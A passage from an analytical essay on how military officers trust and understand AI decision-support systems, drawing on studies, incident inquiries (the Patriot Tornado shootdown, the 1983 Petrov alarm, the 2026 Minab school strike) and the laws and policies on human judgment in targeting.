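The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and stakes, so they don't show that soldiers in general resist machines while civilians obey them. Operational settings may also encourage more reliance than the aircraft and robot experiments did, because in both experiments people committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. Committing first was one of the measures that reduced overreliance in the study by Buçinca and colleagues. Dorn, by contrast, sees the classification before he has formed any view of the compound.

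The aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them. If a system fails to flag a real store, the officer has nothing to approve or reject, and may not realise that she should look for it.

### What officers say would earn their trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who have little time for experiments. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks future generals and admirals will come. Each read nine versions of a scenario in which US Army forces use a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko varied nine features:

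- the platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly casualties it prevented
- its contribution to the mission
- how it was regulated
- which other countries had adopted it

Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for those in the middle and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that collected intelligence, 0.66 for those that protected forces, and lower for those that carried out strikes. Officers also placed more trust in systems that kept some human control, were regulated internationally, and helped the mission while limiting harm to civilians and soldiers.

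These preferences are reasonable, but most are not strong. The difference between the highest and lowest levels of precision, 0.11, is less than half a step on the original five-point scale. It is also unclear how well the survey measures its stated subject, trust in AI for strategic decisions. Officers who read about a new technology used by army forces may have pictured a weapon or a drone rather than a system that advises on whether to go to war.

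In Lee and See's terms, the features mainly concern performance and purpose. Autonomy also concerns process a little, but no feature covered whether an officer could find out why the system made a recommendation. The survey therefore can't show whether officers would value that knowledge or give up some precision to get it.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve these technologies without trusting them.

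People may be especially reluctant to say they trust a machine on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, even when they agreed with its recommendation. No one in the robot group said they had followed the robot's advice blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

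Going by their written reasons, the participants seem to have used their own judgement rather than deferred to the machine. But these reasons are weaker evidence than their behaviour would be, because someone can follow a recommendation and then find a respectable reason for it.

The Australian Army Research Centre tried to avoid this problem by recording people's choices about lethal force in realistic simulations. It concluded that people working with a decision-support system may sometimes ignore its data. That would be a failure of judgment too, if the data were relevant. For example, ignoring a system's report that forty people are asleep in a building does not in itself show that an officer has thought for herself.

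### Language models and plans that look good

Work on language models for military decisions can leave out the user entirely. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, written for the US Air Force's fellowship programme, assesses language models for the battlefield on their "character", "competence" and "control". These criteria could help an army choose a model, but they would not show whether an officer using it would notice a bad recommendation. Marusich and colleagues tested people with a language model's explanations, but their participants were lay volunteers.

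Comparisons of machine plans with human plans also don't measure whether the people who have to approve a plan understand or trust it. The US Air Force reported that in a planning exercise at Nellis, in Nevada, the machine's plans had a viability rating of 97% and the human plans 48%. This is a good reason to let the machine draft plans, at least for problems like those in the exercise.

Two planners might accept a machine's plan that depends on a tanker aircraft reaching its station before dawn. One accepts it because of the machine's track record, as Dorn would, and the other only after checking that the tanker can get there in time. If fog then closed the tanker's airfield, only the second planner would know at once that the plan was at risk.

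The ratings do suggest that people should be careful about replacing the machine's plans with their own. Suppose 97% of machine plans and 48% of human plans would work, and a planner replaces every machine plan she rejects with a human one. Under an extension of the earlier override formula, she would improve the results only if she were more than 35 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one.

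Her task is much easier if she can ask the machine for another plan. If the new plan also has a 97% chance of working, whatever was wrong with the old one, she improves the results as long as she rejects bad plans at a higher rate than good ones. But the second plan might depend on the same tanker. A planner who knows the tanker is the problem can ask for a plan that doesn't need it, whereas one with only a vague doubt may get the same mistake again.

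The Air Force could test for this knowledge in a future exercise. After planners accept a plan, the organisers could change one fact, such as the tanker's arrival time or the weather at an airfield, and ask them whether the plan would still work. The organisers could run the changed scenario and compare the result with each planner's answer. Some changes should leave the plan workable, so that planners who don't understand it can't do well by always predicting failure.

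## Inquiries into incidents: the Patriot shootdowns, the 1983 Soviet alarm and the Minab school strike

The organisers of an exercise can change one fact and ask a planner what follows. After a real incident, investigators have to use logs, wreckage and interviews to work out what people knew, and governments keep much of this evidence secret. But the public record of a few incidents is detailed enough to compare what the people involved knew with what Captain Weir would want to know: what an output depends on, what its evidence doesn't cover and what would change it.

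### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks, and its crew can fire missiles at them. On the night of 22 March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a Patriot crew shot down ZG710, a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, and killed both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent the object an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

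The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available worldwide. An aircraft descending towards the battery with no IFF reply could meet them all. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

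The board also found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the classification, and that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the crew could have tested the classification by waiting, provided they still had time to stop a real missile. The summary doesn't give the length of a safe delay.

The crew knew that the track had met the criteria and had not replied, but it is less clear whether they knew how many other things could meet the same criteria. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

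The crew also had little chance to find out more, because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the battery could use the encrypted IFF Mode 4 but did not have the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board listed the missing codes among the causes. This is a little hard to reconcile with its finding that a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's IFF without warning the airmen, because such a failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

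### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined this incident and a second one in which a Patriot crew shot down a coalition aircraft that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot killed in the second incident as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. A track that did not reply could therefore be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment. Anyone who knew this had a reason to give a missing reply less weight.

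It also found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design would suit a heavy missile attack. But in the 30 days under study, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Suppose, using invented error rates, that the system recognises every missile and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it raises nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms concern friendly aircraft. In a war with 900 missiles and as many flights, about four alarms would still be false, but that is less than half a per cent of the total. Operators who trusted every alarm would therefore be wrong far more often in the first war than in the second, even with the same software. Captain Dorn's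 year of good results has the same weakness, because it reflects only the mix of compounds he has already seen.

This doesn't mean the crews should have trusted the system less across the board. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so a missile that got through could have done great harm. But success against ballistic missiles is little evidence of how well the system recognises anti-radiation missiles, and neither published report mentions Iraq firing any. In Lee and See's terms, the crews' trust needed more functional specificity.

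American and British investigators emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the routes given to pilots. The two accounts are compatible, since a working IFF would have saved the Tornado and narrower criteria might have too, but they suggest different remedies.

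The Defense Science Board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control. That alone might have achieved little, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the authority to decide whether to fire. The crew also needed to know which classifications were doubtful and to have some practice at checking them in under a minute. The army could have spared the crew some of this work by narrowing the classification criteria before the war.

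### Petrov and the five missiles

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. The accepted explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the exhaust of rising missiles.

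Petrov later explained his decision in interviews, including with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

The strength of his first reason depends on how unlikely a US attack was to be small. Suppose a real attack had a 1% chance of showing up as five missiles or fewer, and a malfunction had a 50% chance. Then seeing five missiles multiplies the odds in favour of a malfunction by 50. But Soviet leaders feared a small surprise strike meant to kill them before they could respond. If a real attack had a 25% chance of showing up as so few missiles, the same evidence only doubles the odds.

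In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had put a training scenario into the live system. An officer who doubted alarms only when they showed few missiles would have believed this one. The Americans found the mistake by checking data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

The lack of radar confirmation is harder to assess. Missiles from the United States would have taken some minutes to rise above the horizon of the Soviet radars. If Petrov reported within the first few minutes, as in most retellings, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of radar contact became strong evidence against an attack only as time passed.

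His distrust of a new system was reasonable, but it gave him equal reason to doubt every alarm. Someone who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night but would also have dismissed a real attack. In the override formula, that person would have rejected right and wrong outputs at the same rate.

Petrov did not understand why the system produced this alarm, in the sense that matters for Weir. He did not know that sunlight had caused it, so he could not have said that a different satellite position would have prevented it. But he knew that the system depended on one kind of sensor, and by his own account he knew what a real attack should look like. He could presumably have said that hundreds of launches, or tracks on the radar, would have changed his mind. If his account is accurate, he judged the situation without fully understanding the alarm, using evidence from outside the system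 as Weir used the trade register.

That condition matters because nearly everything we know about his reasoning comes from him. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public learned of it in the 1990s from the memoirs of his former commander, Yuri Votintsev. Petrov gave his reasons years after learning he was right. He told Hoffman about a funny feeling in his gut as well as the number of missiles, and he told the BBC that he had never been completely sure. He also said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. A note made that night could have shown whether he weighed all three reasons then or worked some of them out later.

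We also don't know what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that the Soviet Union would have needed confirmation from several other sources before deciding to retaliate. The mission had an interest in making the Soviet system sound safe, but he was certainly not the only person between the alarm and a launch.

### A school in the target database

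On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

The Pentagon has not released its inquiry report. Officials meant to withhold it at least until after the congressional elections, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in October as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg reconstruction, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources include officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously and described an accumulation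 of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

Death tolls differ by source. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 at the school and the pharmacy next door. Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's figure of 156, including 120 children, and an Iranian state media figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

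The mistake began with an old label. The military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, although plenty of evidence showed that it had changed:

| Evidence | Where it was |
|---|---|
| A fence and a separate entrance for the school, visible by 2016 | Satellite images |
| Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, visible in 2018 | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst's remarks on changes to the site, from 2019 | A system with no connection to the main target database |
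| The school's website and years of activity online | The public internet |
| Dozens of children in the schoolyard in December 2025 | Satellite images |
| Warnings that target records were out of date | The military's own target databases |

The online evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, which The Business Standard published as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The December 2025 image appears in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes reporting by CNN.

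Accounts of what the planners looked at are not entirely consistent. The Free Press Journal repeats a *New York Times* finding that they used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the imagery was older than that, or it showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school, in which case knowing the imagery's date would not have helped anyone catch the mistake.

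It isn't certain what the planners thought the building was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report in which one person said it had been identified as a factory. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March, describes a strike on the neighbouring IRGC base, with coordinates based on old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. To catch the mistake, someone who read "factory" should have asked what it made, while someone aiming at the base needed to ask where the base now ended.

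### What Maven did, and what its users thought it did

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System software for work ranging from targeting to command and control. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

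The site went into Maven along with other potential targets, under a false classification that was already years old. The Los Angeles Times account says that the site "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", but doesn't say whether the software or its users made the recommendation. The New Indian Express cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets during the operation, so it may have helped move the site up the list. The New Indian Express also points out that none of the public reporting shows that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

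The officials said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was not the company's job to vouch for the data in Maven or to spot flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Even if Palantir is right on both points, the staff's belief could have done harm, because they would have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that a record was current. Suppose that 20 of every 100 records are out of date, and that a user thinks the software flags 18 of them and no current ones. When she sees no flag, she will think the chance that the record is out of date is 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. If the software doesn't check for out-of-date records, the chance is still 20%, about eight times what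 she believes. She could know every input to the recommendation and still make this mistake, because it is about what the system was built to do, which Lee and See would call its purpose.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but users also need to know what share of stale records it misses. Otherwise they may again rely on a stale record, with slightly more reason to trust it because the feature didn't flag it.

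### The warnings in the database

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* recalls CNN's earlier finding that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the mistake. This reporting complicates the idea that people at Central Command did not know the intelligence was old.

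According to Harici, adding such a target to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Analysts could not update every record before the war, so they started with moving targets and sites that threatened American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and the record for the IRGC facility beside the school was among those they did not update.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a general warning about the limits of the evidence. They apparently lacked the specific information that would have changed the result, such as the analyst's remarks or a recent image. Other staff may have known less. The public accounts do not establish whether Maven users could see the database warnings, so both stories may be true of different people. Automation bias may describe the staff who left the checking to Maven. It fits the commanders less well, because they overrode a correct warning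 that a machine displayed.

In the commanders' defence, a warning that appears on many records is not much help in choosing between them. Suppose that 200 targets had stale records and 195 were still military sites. A commander who bypassed the warnings would usually have been right, and might have learned from experience to ignore them. But one target in 40 would be wrong, and a strike on a building can usually wait another day. If a wrong strike is more than 39 times as bad as postponing a right one, postponing all 200 would have been better than hitting them all. Looking at a new image of each would have been better still. At 20 minutes an image, that would take about 67 hours of work, or less than a day for four analysts working in shifts. These numbers are invented, and the analysts may have had far more records to check, but the choice was probably not simply between speed and safety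 for every target.

A fixed building can get new occupants without any change in its coordinates, so an old record will still guide a missile accurately to it. Updating moving targets first makes sense because their positions change fastest, but an officer who understood that the recommendation depended on how the building's use was labeled would have put sites near homes and schools high on the list of records to check.

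Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting quickly in an emergency, particularly when a country starts the operation by choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act because they thought a missile was coming at them, whereas the Minab planners' deadline came from their own government.

### Five checks on the same record

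Reviewers of a target normally include intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The Free Press Journal reported that in this case they remained highly confident that the site belonged to the IRGC. How well a series of reviewers catches errors depends on where they get their information. If five reviewers each miss half of all errors, independently of one another, about 3% of errors get past all five. If all five rely on the same database record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and close to half could get through. The later reviewers may also feel more confident because the earlier ones agreed.

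A civilian-harm specialist, whose work includes mapping the civilians around a target, might have provided new information. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. United Nations investigators nevertheless concluded that the United States had failed in its duty under the law of war to do everything feasible to verify the target.

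Maven could have contributed to the strike without any fault in the program, because it affected how people checked targets. It allowed a small staff to prepare many more targets in the time available, which left less time to examine each one, and some users may have skipped checks because they thought Maven was doing them. Some people conclude that people and data were to blame rather than the software. This view has considerable merit, although it separates the software too sharply from the people using it. A clerk with a paper list could have passed on the same label, and a US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued.

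### What inquiries can and cannot establish

An inquiry can show how a failure happened, but claims about what people would have done are much less certain. The British board could compare ZG710's recorded flight with the Patriot's written criteria, so it had good grounds for saying that an IFF reply would have prevented the classification. The board also thought it likely that a wider picture would have helped the crew, but nobody can test what they would have done with better information in the minute they had.

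Hindsight makes such claims look stronger than they are. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. We know that the object on the Patriot's display was a Tornado with a faulty IFF, so it seems obvious that the crew should have waited. If it had been a missile and they had waited too long, an inquiry might have criticised them for hesitating. Hindsight also makes Petrov's reasons look better, because no missiles came.

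Incidents also can't show how often understanding would have prevented harm, because investigators rarely examine the decisions that went well. Suppose officers approve 1,000 recommendations, deferring to the system in 900 cases and judging for themselves in 100, and that 18 of the 900 and 2 of the 100 turn out to be wrong. The error rate is 2% either way, but an investigator who looks only at the mistakes will find that officers deferred in 18 of the 20. To learn whether judging helped, the investigator also needs to know how officers made the 980 correct decisions.

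Those records hardly exist. The nine Patriot engagements are rare documented cases in which relying on the system worked, but the published summary doesn't describe how the crews reached their decisions. Nobody has published how many of the targets hit on the first day in Iran had equally old records, or how many of those records were still correct. Petrov is famous because he rejected an alarm and was right, but we know little about other officers who quietly did the same, or who accepted an alarm until someone else caught the mistake.

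The people who control the evidence often have a stake in what it shows. Palantir has a product to defend, the officials who blame cuts or commanders may have careers to protect, and the Pentagon decides what to release. Even with access to classified material, the Defense Science Board found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of a failure.

An army could collect better evidence by having officers record their reasons before each strike and then inspecting a random sample of targets, including those that nobody complained about. At Minab, the military had not even completed its usual damage assessment by early July. Cohen reports that the first two stages, done within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun. One source said it could have run alongside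 the inquiry, while a US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it.

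## Rules on the use of force: what they require a person to grasp

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. United Nations investigators applied this duty when they faulted the United States over the Minab strike. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

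A rule about machine recommendations could require a reliable system, a person's approval or a person's understanding. An army can meet the first requirement by testing its software and the second by having Captain Dorn approve the recommendations, but only the third requires someone who understands them, as Captain Weir does.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not mention understanding. It requires attackers to verify the target and to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a school, house or other normally civilian building is in military use, attackers must presume that it is not.

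Feasible checking depends on the circumstances. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The Patriot crew had about a minute, while the Minab planners could probably have waited a day. A more accurate system doesn't make checking less feasible. If Dorn can open the trade register in a minute and isn't under fire, the check is equally feasible whether the system is right 90% or 99% of the time.

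A commander could object that spending a minute on each of 1,000 compounds would take nearly 17 hours, and that her officers have more important work than checks that rarely find a problem. That objection is fair if she can tell which recommendations most need checking.

Courts allow commanders to make reasonable mistakes. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. To identify disproportionate attacks, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this imaginary person the reasonable commander and apply much the same test to the verification of targets. The test excludes hindsight, which is fair to people like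 the Patriot crew. But the available information includes what an officer could reasonably have obtained, so Dorn can't defend himself by saying that the register wasn't on his screen.

A German case shows how far trust in a source can go. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. An informant had said that only insurgents were at the scene, and Klein had his staff check this with the informant at least seven times. The informant was wrong, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation, and in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation, partly because it found that Klein had used the reconnaissance available to him. His critics reply that the American pilots had offered to fly low over the tankers first, which might have scattered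 the crowd.

Asking one informant seven times is weak verification, because someone who is mistaken the first time will probably be mistaken the seventh. When an officer reruns a classifier on the same footage, that is just as weak a check.

### Whether a tested system is enough

Lawyers who would let an officer rely on a tested system can cite the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which accepts that those who decide on an attack act on information from others and cannot know every target personally. These lawyers can treat a classifier with good test results as one more source. Michael Schmitt, who has argued that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, emphasises that the law requires reasonable decisions, not certainty. If a system identifies stores better than tired analysts do, an officer who ignores it may be neglecting a feasible precaution.

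The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 gives this side some support. American planners mistook the building for a Yugoslav supply directorate. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor advised against charging senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. But the committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. An individual can therefore avoid criminal blame for trusting a bad source while the state is still responsible for how it checked its targets.

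The main argument on the other side also comes from the 1987 commentary, which requires those who decide to call for more information if they have even slight doubt. Article 57 requires attackers to verify the compound they are about to hit, whereas test results concern compounds in general. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argue in *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021) that the law does not forbid opaque AI as such. But users of a fully opaque system may be so unable to foresee or explain what it does that using it could violate the law.

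Asaf Lubin's *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022) argues that the law should also hold the agencies that produce targeting intelligence to a standard of reasonableness, which would shift part of the duty away from the commander. This suits machine recommendations well, since an officer on shift can't test a classifier. She must still make the checks that only she can make, such as asking who moved into an old depot last month.

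Relying on the system seems to satisfy Article 57 when an officer has good test results and no feasible way to check further. Good test results do not replace a useful check that the officer could feasibly make.

### American policy and the voluntary declarations

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires training in how a weapon's autonomous functions work and what their limits are, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. This wording may have changed since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written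 by a former member of the US delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the aim was to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A commander may exercise judgment when she decides where and for how long to switch on an air-defence weapon, and then never see the individual targets. So the directive does not guarantee that anyone will judge a particular recommendation.

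In 2023, the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. Under the declaration, states should train people who use or approve these systems to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems, so that they can make judgments suited to the context and resist automation bias.

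After such a course, Dorn might know that his classifier does worse in towns than in open country, and so have a reason to take more care with this compound. That would be an improvement, but he could know this about the system in general without knowing what this recommendation depends on.

A blueprint from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, comes closer to what Weir needs. The summits also cover decision support and software that generates targets, according to Just Security. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. It says that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. An output is a particular recommendation, so this goes beyond knowing the system's limits. However, the "relevant personnel" could be engineers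 who audit the system months later. The blueprint also lists both understanding and trust but gives no guidance for an officer who has only one of them.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the declaration, which stressed human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China did not sign it.

### The experts' report of September 2026

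Governments have spent far longer discussing weapons that choose their own targets. They do this in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block wording it opposes. It adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, which officially counted as 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

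The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the last meetings, Israel's delegate welcomed the new order because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. She argued that people might instead exercise judgment through the system's design, the limits they set for a mission and the decision to activate it. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person would have no time to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh's delegate worried instead that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural".

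The Red Cross took a middle position at the same meeting. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In its view, they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Britain's delegate connected this to Article 57, which requires judgments about expected effects. Armed forces then put those judgments into practice through measures of control.

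Anticipating a weapon's effects means answering what-if questions, such as whether it would still strike if a civilian bus drove into the area. A commander can learn some of the answers from realistic tests without knowing how the software works. Shen made a similar argument about running a model at will. The commander still needs to know that buses matter and whether any run through the area.

The group also weakened its wording on what users must know. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have required states to ensure, through testing and training, that the capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects of these weapons "are understood". On 3 September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had amended the paragraph because an understanding is "difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations transcript. The new wording was "can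 be understood". When he presented the adopted report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

Changing "are understood" to "can be understood" makes the requirement about the weapon instead of the people using it. A state could then comply with a system whose effects a specialist could work out, even if nobody on shift had done so. In den Bosch had a point, because no government can guarantee what an officer understands. But it can test whether the officer can predict what the weapon will do, as the Air Force could test its planners.

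The adopted report also leaves out several terms from the drafts. The July draft had required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version refers to none of the four and no longer mentions ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. In den Bosch had told delegates that some of them did not regard such words as agreed terms in the law of war. The adopted report relies instead on control, judgment and effects that people could understand.

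Even the references to control and human judgment may add little. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that they create no legal standard beyond existing law. If other governments read them the same way, what an officer must grasp still depends on Article 57.

The treaty's parties held their Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. A News reports that more than 95 countries expressed support there for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A News quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the way to a binding treaty was "still open", while the Red Cross regretted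 a missed opportunity.

### Advice that falls outside the weapons talks

A binding treaty on these lines would not have covered Weir's decision, because the talks concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and her system can't fire anything. On the last evening, in den Bosch also distinguished between a class of targets from which the weapon itself chooses and a particular group, such as one military formation, that the attackers have identified themselves.

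This distinction becomes unclear when software identifies the targets. Suppose an officer approves a list of 200 proposed targets in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A person has formally chosen each target, so the missiles fired at them are not autonomous weapons, although the software did most of the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Klaudia Klonowska has similarly argued that the duty to review new weapons, in Article 36 of the same protocol, should extend to decision-support systems.

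A wider definition would lead to more testing before use. That alone wouldn't help the officer with 18 seconds, who may still have no time to find out what a thoroughly reviewed system's recommendation depends on.

The table compares what the main texts require a person to understand.

| Text | What a person must understand | Covers advice that a person must approve? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
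| Article 57 | Nothing by name, only what feasible verification takes | Yes | On parties to the protocol |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | How the weapon's autonomy works, and its limits | Only within a weapon system | Within the US military |
| Political Declaration | The system's capabilities and limits | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint | The system's outputs | Yes | No |
| Experts' report of 2026 | Use and effects, which it must be possible to understand | No | No |

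The only text that mentions understanding outputs is voluntary, so Weir's army has to look to Article 57 and its national rules for a binding duty.

The Red Cross treats decision support systems separately from autonomous weapons. It accepts that decision support can help commanders obey the law by giving them more information sooner. But it insists that these systems should support human decisions, not replace them, and that people must make the legal assessments. It also warns that speed and automation bias can turn human approval into a formality. This position comes closer to requiring human judgment than anything in the experts' report, though it is the view of a humanitarian body and does not bind states.

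### Where trust is enough and where it is not

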